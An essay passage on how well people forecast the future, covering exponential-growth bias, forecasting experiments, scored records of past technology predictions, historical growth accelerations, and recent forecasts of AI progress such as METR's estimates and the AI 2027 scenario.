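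The third experiment is better evidence because everyone was told the same current number of cases and the same doubling time. Everyone estimated the number of cases fifteen days later, but half also estimated it for every third day along the way. Those who went step by step gave final estimates 2.7 times as high as the others did.

*Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) tested a still simpler remedy, describing the same growth differently. The correct answers correspond to an outbreak that starts at 974 cases and grows for thirty days. At the faster rate, it doubles ten times, as in the example at the start of this section.

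| What participants learned about the outbreak | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Grows 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

For the faster outbreak, the median answer was seventeen times as high when people were given a doubling time instead of a percentage, but still only about a quarter of the correct answer. Each group had just over a hundred people.

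Graphs can also help if they use the right scale. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that their 521 participants extended straight lines precisely and with hardly any bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a pandemic study of 122 people, participants greatly underestimated growth on ordinary graphs but came close to the correct values on logarithmic ones. The kind of graph evidently matters, because a simple graphical aid made no difference in Levy and Tasoff's study.

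Another method is to use the inverse of the growing quantity. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series that shrank, such as the area of land per person instead of the number of people. The median student now took account of between 54 and 65 per cent of the exponent, and the best quarter of the group extrapolated correctly. Someone thinking about the future of computing could likewise ask what a fixed calculation will cost, rather than how many calculations a machine will do.

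These results suggest a limited capacity that simple tools can greatly extend, but only if people want to use them. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that participants strongly overestimated their accuracy. In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people were overconfident even about how well they could answer such questions with a spreadsheet. Someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it, so the error can persist for lack of effort even when working it out with a pencil could correct it.

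A forecast can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. On 24 March 2020 the United States had about 54,000 confirmed cases. An unbiased forecaster who assumed that cases would keep doubling every three days would have predicted about 1.7 million by 8 April, four times the actual count of around 430,000. The count was lower partly because most states had by then ordered people to stay at home. In these experiments, participants only have to follow a curve that the researchers have chosen. Vinge and his critics disagreed about whether computing will keep doubling, level off or speed up, and practice with compound interest would not resolve that disagreement.

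### The same person in ten years

People may also misjudge how much they themselves will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied this in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), using data from more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants described their personality, values or tastes ten years earlier, and others predicted what theirs would be ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the change 30-year-olds predicted with the change 40-year-olds remembered, since both cover the decade from 30 to 40. Across the age range, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. They knew they had changed a good deal but seemed to think they had more or less finished changing.

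A smaller study in the same paper measured this in money. People offered an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others offered only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

One objection to the main comparison is that it relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson had partly answered this by checking a separate survey that measured the personalities of several thousand Americans twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were about as large as the remembered ones, but the survey did not cover values or tastes.

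The other objection is statistical, and harder to answer. Suppose that over the next ten years half of a group will come to like jazz one point more on a seven-point scale, the other half will like it one point less, and nobody can tell who will go which way. The best guess for each person is no change, yet everyone will move by one point. So people who forecast as well as possible would still appear to have the illusion. The concert study is less open to this objection, since people who know that their tastes may change in some unknown direction ought to offer less for a ticket. Its weakness is that a band may get worse in ten years.

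If the illusion is real, a forecaster could correctly predict the machines of 2060 but wrongly assume that people will want what she wants today. L. A. Paul's worry about experiences that change a person's preferences applies in a mild form to every decade of an ordinary life. In ordinary life, though, a 30-year-old can correct for this by asking 40-year-olds about their preferences.

### Training and teams

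In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Barbara Mellers and colleagues tested whether ordinary volunteers could learn to forecast real events. A research agency of the US intelligence services ran the tournament. Volunteers estimated the probability that, for example, a certain leader would still be in office on a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or with others. The training taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average estimates when several were available.

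The tournament used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16. Both training and teamwork improved the scores. Welton Chang and colleagues later looked at four years of the tournament in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) and found that less than an hour of training had improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent.

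The training was assigned at random, so these gains are hard to attribute to better forecasters choosing to take it. The gains from training alone are modest, but it took only an hour. They are the best experimental evidence that some bad forecasting comes from a lack of effort. However, most of the questions closed within about a year, and scored forecasts that reach decades ahead are much rarer. Each question also came with its possible answers, so the volunteers did not have to think of the outcomes themselves.

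These experiments need answers that the researchers can recognise and mark. Researchers can therefore measure how badly people handle a known curve or a listed outcome, and how much a tool or an hour's teaching helps. They can't set a question about something nobody has thought of, the difficulty that troubled Popper and MacIntyre. So researchers can learn a lot from experiments about failures of effort and limits of capacity, but hardly anything about limits in principle.

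### When more imagination makes forecasts worse

Vinge advised computer professionals to work out several credible scenarios instead of trusting one projection. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who later led the tournament project with Mellers, describes a danger in this approach. In one exercise, he asked experts to judge how likely Canada was to hold together or break up, and then to imagine various ways each might happen. Afterwards, many of the imagined futures seemed more likely to them, and probabilities that should have added up to 100 per cent came to well over that.

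An expert might give the break-up of Canada a 30 per cent chance. She then considers six stories of how it might happen, finds each one plausible, and gives each 15 per cent. Her estimates now add up to 90 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many different ideas, probably because they were more willing to take each new story seriously. It was weaker among the hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. The foxes were the better forecasters in his other studies, so the exercise did the most harm to the people whose habits of thought were usually the most useful.

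Scenarios can still reveal a possibility that a forecaster had missed, and she can then adjust her probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. But she shouldn't treat how easily she can tell a story as a measure of how likely it is.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that the same thing happens within a single story. In their best-known problem, they describe Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. About 85 per cent of a group of students thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events,

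P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since the last term can't be more than 1, adding B can never make the whole more likely. Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy.

Some psychologists replied that people don't always use "probable" in the mathematical sense, and that the error shrinks when the question asks about numbers of people. That is a reasonable objection to the Linda experiment, but it has less force against another in the same paper, in which professional forecasters at a 1982 conference gave numerical probabilities. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the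 more specific combination of invasion and suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

Each uncertain detail added to a picture of life after a singularity makes the whole picture less likely to be right. Suppose a novelist describes such a world with ten details, each 80 per cent likely if all the earlier ones are right. The chance that she is right about everything is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Yet readers will probably find the world more convincing with every detail she adds. A forecaster who says only that energy will still be limited is far more likely to be right, but that forecast doesn't help anyone picture the world.

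That also affects how much weight to give Vinge's report that science-fiction writers had run into an opaque wall. Their work depends on convincing detail, so they would notice quickly when they could no longer supply it. The experiments give no reason to think that they had also become unable to imagine the future in outline.

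## How past forecasts and past accelerations turned out

Anyone can now check how well people fifty or a hundred years ago predicted the future, including developments that nobody around them had thought of. Experiments are more limited, because experimenters can only ask questions whose answers they will recognise.

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, began *Profiles of the Future* (1962) with two chapters on why predictions fail. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has the relevant facts but doesn't see, or won't accept, what follows from them. Clarke's examples include J. W. Campbell, a Canadian professor (not the editor who turned Vinge down), who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. His mathematics was correct, but he assumed the rocket would climb so slowly that it would waste most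 of its fuel. The Saturn V that took people to the Moon in 1969 weighed about 2,900 tonnes, and the capsule that brought them home weighed about 5 tonnes. That is roughly a quarter of a tonne at take-off per pound returned, so Campbell's estimate was about four million times too high.

A *failure of imagination* happens when the crucial facts have not yet been discovered. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never find out what the stars are made of. In 1859, two years after he died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in starlight.

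Campbell didn't try hard enough, since he could have found his mistake by testing a few other flight paths. Comte's error is closer to Popper's case, because nobody in 1835 had the knowledge he needed. But he could have avoided it without predicting the discovery if he had left out the word "never".

### Heinlein's steepening curve

The American science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein thought that most forecasters were too cautious. In "Where To?", an essay published in the magazine *Galaxy* in 1952, he drew a curve of human achievement that had long been getting steeper and asked how to continue it to the year 2000. He wrote that timid people let the curve flatten out and others continued it in a straight line, but he saw no reason for either and expected it to keep getting steeper. His rules of thumb were that a common-sense prediction will turn out too timid, and that the more extravagant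 a prediction sounds, the more likely it is to come true.

He followed this with about twenty predictions of his own. Twelve are definite enough to check, with half a point for those that came partly true:

| Prediction | The world in 2000 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone will fit in a handbag | Hundreds of millions of people had one | 1 |
| Contraception will transform relations between the sexes | It had done so in much of the world | 1 |
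| Humanity will not destroy itself | It had not | 1 |
| No world state will form, and communism will vanish | The Soviet Union had gone, but Communists still ruled China | ½ |
| A continental radar net with an electronic brain will control all aircraft | Radar and computers helped human controllers | ½ |
| People will have explored the solar system and begun a starship | Probes had visited most of the planets, but nobody was building a starship | ½ |
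| New technology will make every existing house obsolete in fifteen years | Most houses still used familiar methods | 0 |
| Medicine will conquer cancer, colds and tooth decay | All three remained common | 0 |
| Explorers will find intelligent life on Mars | Nobody had found any life there | 0 |
| A thousand miles an hour will cost a cent a mile | Concorde flew faster, but at a luxury price | 0 |
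| Fish and yeast will be the main sources of protein | Neither was | 0 |
| An amendment will in effect abolish the American states | Nobody had come close to passing one | 0 |

That makes 4½ out of 12, or about 38 per cent, and one of the full points is for predicting that humanity would survive. In five of the six complete failures, Heinlein expected more change than came, and the sixth was a wrong guess about Mars. He also listed things that people would *not* get soon, including time travel, faster-than-light ships and robots that behave like people. He was right about all of these as of 2000, so being extravagant did not make his predictions more accurate.

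His mistake was to treat progress as one curve. Airliners cruised at about 100 miles an hour in the mid-1920s and nearly 600 by 1960. Another sixfold rise would have taken them to 3,600 by the mid-1990s, but they still fly at slightly under 600. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay wrote that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Some inventions, such as automated grocery stores, had become feasible, he wrote, but people didn't want them. Electronics was the only field where a forecaster would have expected too little. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* similarly cites computers and wireless telephones as technologies that did better than even some of their makers expected.

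### The field that should have been hardest

Kay was discussing the work behind *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They listed one hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred passed.

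Forecasts about computers and communications had the best record, even though hardly any field changed faster between 1967 and 2000, which suggests that speed alone does not defeat imagination. About 80 per cent of them were right, against less than about half in every other field. The panel's favourites included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and its least favourite was human hibernation lasting months or years. Albright argues that forecasters had a trend to follow, because computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967. Falling costs also let more people experiment with computers, which kept the trend going.

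This way of marking favours fast fields, though. Most of the forecasts said that something would exist by 2000, and such a forecast still counts as right if the thing arrives twenty years early. A 1967 forecast that the fastest computers would be a hundred times as powerful by 2000 would have counted as right, even though they became more than a million times as powerful. This is how Kay could say that people underestimated electronics even though Albright's panel scored the electronics forecasts highest.

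A stricter rule removes most of this advantage. Fye and three colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if its timing was off by no more than 30 per cent of its time span, so a 20-year forecast could be up to six years early or late. Forecasts about computers and robots still did better than the rest, though the reasons were not clear from the data.

Military forecasts from the 1990s were more accurate about information technology than about weapons and vehicles. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from works of that decade, including a thriller. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them, giving partial credit for partly correct forecasts. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and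 vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti conclude that "the long-term future of technology is not unknowable", which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's phrase, though they were writing about a period without superhuman minds.

How steadily something changes may matter more for forecasting than how fast it changes. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the 30 per cent rule to 435 forecasts on many subjects, and 152 of them (35 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was 37 per cent for technology and 41 per cent for population. It was lowest for the economy, at 18 per cent, although the economy grows far more slowly than computing power. However, more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did worse than trend analysis overall, so the method may partly explain the low rate.

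Mullins found that distant forecasts succeeded about as often as near ones, with a success rate of 34 per cent at ten years and 36 per cent beyond twenty. But the rule for counting a forecast as successful allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, which makes distant forecasts easier to get right. Fye's group had used the same rule and found a success rate of only 14 per cent beyond ten years, so the result evidently depends heavily on which forecasts are chosen.

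Philip Tetlock's long-range data cover things that rarely change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, analysed judgements from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change within 5, 10 or 25 years. They scored how well forecasters separated the cases where something happened from those where it didn't, with 0.5 being guesswork and 1 perfect. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons even at 25 years, and generalists 0.89. It suggests that the questions were probably easier than those about faster-moving events and the forecasters were probably unusually good.

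So people can forecast a fast-moving field when it follows a steady trend, and a slow-moving one when little happens in it. Neither result shows how well they would forecast if a trend suddenly broke, which is what Vinge expected.

Forecasters also seem better at predicting machines than at predicting how machines will change society. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts did little better than anyone else.

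### Seven per cent or eighty-six

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a singularity, has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were right. Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, checked the list an admirer cited for this figure and found that 7 per cent were right. Luu scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent.

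Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by expecting exponential or faster growth almost everywhere. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year annually, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop falling. Luu says life expectancy was rising at the time by 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide rise came from poor countries catching up. Even in computing, engineers already expected the fastest gains to be temporary.

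The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record in Luu's comparison. He got everything right, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. But a hit rate means little without a baseline, because anyone can score 100 per cent by predicting near-certain events such as the sun rising.

Luke Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasts that would support firmer conclusions and mostly failed to find them. His Open Philanthropy review, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, reports that forecasters rarely said how confident they were, had little incentive to be accurate and often used vague words. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Mullins found that the same forecasters had predicted a light personal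 rocket weapon for 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the claims on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, but admits that other readings are possible. If they gave each item a 90 per cent chance and 45 per cent came true, their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and gave every item a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25.

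Our tendency to remember the prophets who were right can also distort the results. Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to avoid this selection bias by scoring Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction. *The track record of futurists seems fine* explains that they had thought seriously about technology but had clearly not become famous for being right. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that their non-fiction predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

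Kott and Perconti's high score is partly due to lenient marking. They dropped forecasts too vague to judge and counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had a working, tested system. Their list also contains pairs of near-opposites, about half of which come true whatever happens. For example, one forecast was that electromagnetic guns would not be available on land or in the air, and another was that a gunship would carry one.

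A far more profound limitation, they say, is that they didn't count the technologies nobody predicted. A forecaster who foresaw three inventions and missed thirty would still score 100 per cent. Clarke had tried to list such surprises in 1962. He thought that people had long expected flying machines, submarines and robots, but that nobody had expected X-rays, nuclear energy or photography. Hit rates therefore measure how well people judge the possibilities they have thought of, but are a poor measure of the failure of imagination in Clarke's sense.

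### The acceleration that has already happened

Past accelerations offer another test. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides two million years of economic history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Since nobody measured output for most of that time, he relied on estimates that other researchers had derived from population. In his revision of May 2000, one model fits the data with four modes:

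| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 267 times |
| Transition | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times |

Hanson thinks the 58-year mode mainly smooths the change from farming to industry. Growth became about 57 times faster between farming and industry, and about 15,300 times faster between foraging and industry. He preferred a model with only three modes and more gradual transitions between them. Its doubling times are 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, which is a total speed-up of about 35,600 times. In both models, the usual rate of economic growth has already risen far more than a thousandfold.

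This is a problem for the assumption behind the argument from speed, that foresight covers a fixed amount of change. If foragers could see 20 years ahead, a 15,300-fold speed-up should have cut our horizon to about 11 hours. If farmers could see 20 years ahead, ours should now be about four months. Yet Kahn and Wiener got nearly half their list right over 33 years. Economic output may be a poor measure of the change that matters to forecasters, since a drought could upset a forager's life without affecting the world economy. Writing, statistics and other tools have also extended people's foresight, as we would expect if it is limited partly by their capacity.

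But the speed-up took thousands of years, so nobody lived through all of it, and each generation could get used to a pace only slightly different from its parents'. People would not have that chance if the pace of change rose a thousandfold within one lifetime.

The numbers are also rough. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". A contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, an online discussion, doubts that we can learn more from such data with elaborate mathematics than with an ordinary argument. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, describes a smoother acceleration instead. The economy took about 1,000 years to double after the year 0, then about 600, 200 and 100, and only 15 by 1975, after which doublings took longer again.

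Forecasts that extend a past acceleration can be badly wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Weeks before that date, world population is a little over eight billion and growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

Hanson tested his own models using only data up to 1900. The four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-mode model predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold. The four-mode result is impressive, but the model predicted only total output, not inventions such as aeroplanes or antibiotics. Hanson also chose the form of the model knowing how the twentieth century had gone, and the industrial acceleration was well under way by 1900.

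A harder test would use only what people knew before a transition. Nobody in 1700 had Hanson's data, but someone who did could have seen one great acceleration and guessed that another might come. If she had expected it to be as large as the first, she would have overestimated its size nearly fivefold, but she would have been right that growth could speed up enormously. Hanson makes the same kind of guess about the next transition, and his preferred model suggests an economy that doubles every week or two. He admits that this sounds fantastic, but adds that similar predictions would have too before the earlier transitions.

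### Who saw industry coming?

Foragers left no written forecasts, so we can't know whether any of them imagined farming. The Industrial Revolution is a better case, because many people alive when it began wrote about the economy.

The leading economists mostly expected growth to end. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine entered commercial use. He thought a country would stop advancing once it had acquired all the wealth that its land and situation allowed. David Ricardo gave a more exact account in 1817. Suppose ten labourers can grow 100 sacks of grain on the best land, 80 on the next best and 60 on the worst, and need 60 sacks to live on. While farmers use only the best land, they make a profit of 40 sacks. As the population grows, they have to cultivate the second grade, where the profit is 20. Landlords can then charge 20 sacks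 more for the best land, so profit falls to 20 there as well. Once farmers need the worst land, profit is zero everywhere and nobody has a reason to invest. Ricardo knew that machines and better farming could postpone this stationary state, but he saw them as interruptions to the trend.

Between 1801 and 1901, the population of Great Britain grew from about 10.5 million to 37 million, and average income more than doubled. Coal supplied energy that would otherwise have required enormous forests, and ships brought grain from abroad. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that the classical economists held a theory that ruled out the industrial revolution. They were the best experts available, but they got the outline of the change wrong even though it had already started around them.

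Two earlier or less orthodox writers did better. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, published soon after his death in 1626, describes an island whose rulers employ teams of researchers. They have submarines, some ability to fly, artificial materials and ways to carry sound over long distances. The Marquis de Condorcet, hiding from arrest during the French Revolution, predicted in 1793–94 that science would let smaller areas of land feed more people and less labour make more goods. He also expected longer lives, insurance for old age and equal rights for women. He considered the danger of overpopulation, but thought people would have learned to limit births by the time it arose. Malthus wrote his essay on population partly to refute him.

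Neither man described a railway or a factory town. Bacon had explained in his *Novum Organum* of 1620 why such things are hard to foresee. He wrote that if someone had described only the effects of cannon before they were invented, people would have imagined larger catapults. Hardly anyone would have thought of an explosive blast, because they had seen nothing like it. He concluded that nature probably still held many useful things unlike anything yet known. He correctly predicted that people would find them by searching systematically, though he could not say what they would be.

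We read Bacon and Condorcet as forecasters because parts of their work came true, so we should not infer too much from their successes. Condorcet also expected war to disappear, which has not happened. Isaac Newton thought as hard about the distant future as anyone of his time, but he did so largely by studying biblical prophecy, from which he calculated that the world would not end before 2060. To find out how common foresight was, we would need a fair sample of everyone who had an opinion about the future, and most people before 1800 left no writing.

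Some of the surviving records are also false. In 1862 the publisher Charles Hindley printed verses that foretold carriages without horses and thoughts flying round the world, and attributed them to Mother Shipton, a legendary Yorkshire prophetess of the sixteenth century. He later admitted that the verses were his own. Britain already had railways and the telegraph when he wrote them.

The minds before and after the two transitions were also all human, so the transitions are evidence about faster growth and new knowledge but not about greater intelligence. Hanson includes one earlier stage, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. That stage ended when people appeared, which is the change Vinge's goldfish comparison is about, but no creature before then could have made a forecast.

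## Forecasts of AI progress since 2021

Since 2021, a few people have written year-by-year forecasts of AI progress, and enough time has passed to check them. Vinge thought AI would probably bring about the singularity, so these forecasts are the closest we have to a test of his claim that we can't imagine the world after it. The test is weak because people still direct AI research and progress has not sped up much. The best estimate is that AI now improves about twice as fast as it did until late 2025, while Broderick was writing about a speedup of a thousand times.

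### Twice as fast

The estimate comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall best guess is that the pace has doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR credits about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

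Public data show an earlier acceleration of about the same size. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that the best score on the index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed on human experts, that an AI has a given chance of completing, usually 50 or 80 per cent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the 50 per cent horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, which is growth of about 3.6 times a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, puts more recent growth at about ten times a year. At that rate the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as over the whole series.

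Time horizons measure progress unevenly, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

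If everything else had sped up as much as AI, a foresight horizon of 20 years would have shrunk to 10. The pace would have to double nine more times to reach Broderick's thousandfold acceleration. So these forecasts can show how well people foresee a fast-moving field in which machines have started to help, but not how well anyone would foresee an acceleration that large.

### Five years in advance

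In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the earlier ones had happened as he described. At several points he found his story implausible but kept it because he couldn't think of anything better. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it.

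In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's essay with him and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo did best on the direction of the technology. He predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer in teams, which he called bureaucracies. Developers now call the notes chain of thought and the teams agents. Kokotajlo said he had just kept asking what the obvious next step was and had been rather lucky with the exact years.

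His forecasts had mixed results. He expected companies to spend more than $100 million on training a model by 2023 and to earn it back that year, which happened. He also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and by his own count billions already do. But he thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, and it got worse, partly because new factories took longer to build than he expected.

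Kokotajlo did worst on particular events, especially political ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had predicted mid-2024, and that AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had predicted. He expected floods of AI propaganda to split the internet, with American liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong about the propaganda, though he notes that nobody has good data on its effects. He had extrapolated from the technology companies' politics in 2021, which later changed.

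He was also right about some things for the wrong reasons. He predicted that capable agents would arrive in 2025 because developers would train language models on games such as Diplomacy. The agents arrived that year, but developers had trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. The essay was therefore more useful for anticipating what AI could do in 2025 than how developers would train it.

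Two things should temper admiration for Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. First, he graded his own predictions, with a friendly interviewer, and many were too vague to score. Scott Alexander, who declared on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, is also one of his co-authors on a later scenario. Second, people still discuss the essay because it turned out well. In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce a story from that year that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair challenge, but a single success isn't enough to estimate how often the method works.

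The essay does answer a point from the literature on unawareness, that a forecaster can't assign a probability to something she hasn't thought of. Writing out the details led Kokotajlo to a question he hadn't considered. While writing about 2026, he began to wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings and how companies would shape those answers. He told Collier that he thought to ask only because he had reached that part of the story. Companies did at first train their chatbots to deny having feelings, as he had predicted, and some later allowed less scripted answers.

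According to the introduction to *What 2026 looks like*, he meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." The published version stops at 2026.

### AI 2027, at about three-quarters speed

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the continuation, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In this scenario, AI agents take over coding at a leading company in early 2027. They then automate the rest of AI research, and superintelligence arrives before the end of that year. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to make the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He accepts that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely.

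The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace the project had predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while coding benchmarks and company valuations were behind. The project had expected a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, which OpenAI reached in October.

The 65 per cent is an average over categories of prediction, chosen so that computing power, which accounted for seven of the fifteen predictions, would not dominate. The mean of the individual predictions is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. Time horizons were on schedule compared with the authors' model, but a third behind compared with their published graph, which contained an error.

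In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo put his at about 75. Some of the rise may be due to a change in which predictions were scored. The project had dropped older predictions from the comparison, including those of benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among its clearer misses.

AI 2027 got most of the general picture for 2025 right. Agents were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and programmers took to them quickly while ordinary people rarely used them. But the scenario put one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its authors now think the leader is at most two months ahead. The chapter "China Wakes Up" had China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. The largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public mind, which showed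 no increase in the survey they had chosen. Like the 2021 essay, AI 2027 predicted the technology better than it predicted how governments and the public would respond, the same pattern Wise had found in forecasts from before the Second World War.

None of this covers the part of *AI 2027* that would test Vinge's claim. *AI 2027* warns that its forecasts are much less certain after 2026, partly because the effects of AI start to compound then. It also calls its task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war, except that history offers even less guidance. Kokotajlo told Collier that the new scenario looks fewer years ahead than his 2021 essay but further in technological change. The essay had to forecast the move from text predictors to agents, while *AI 2027* also has to forecast very large teams of agents, machines that keep learning after training, completely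 new designs and the intelligence explosion.

He measures foresight against the amount of change, as in the argument from speed, and expects it to get worse as that amount grows. He still completed the scenario.

### What the dates depend on

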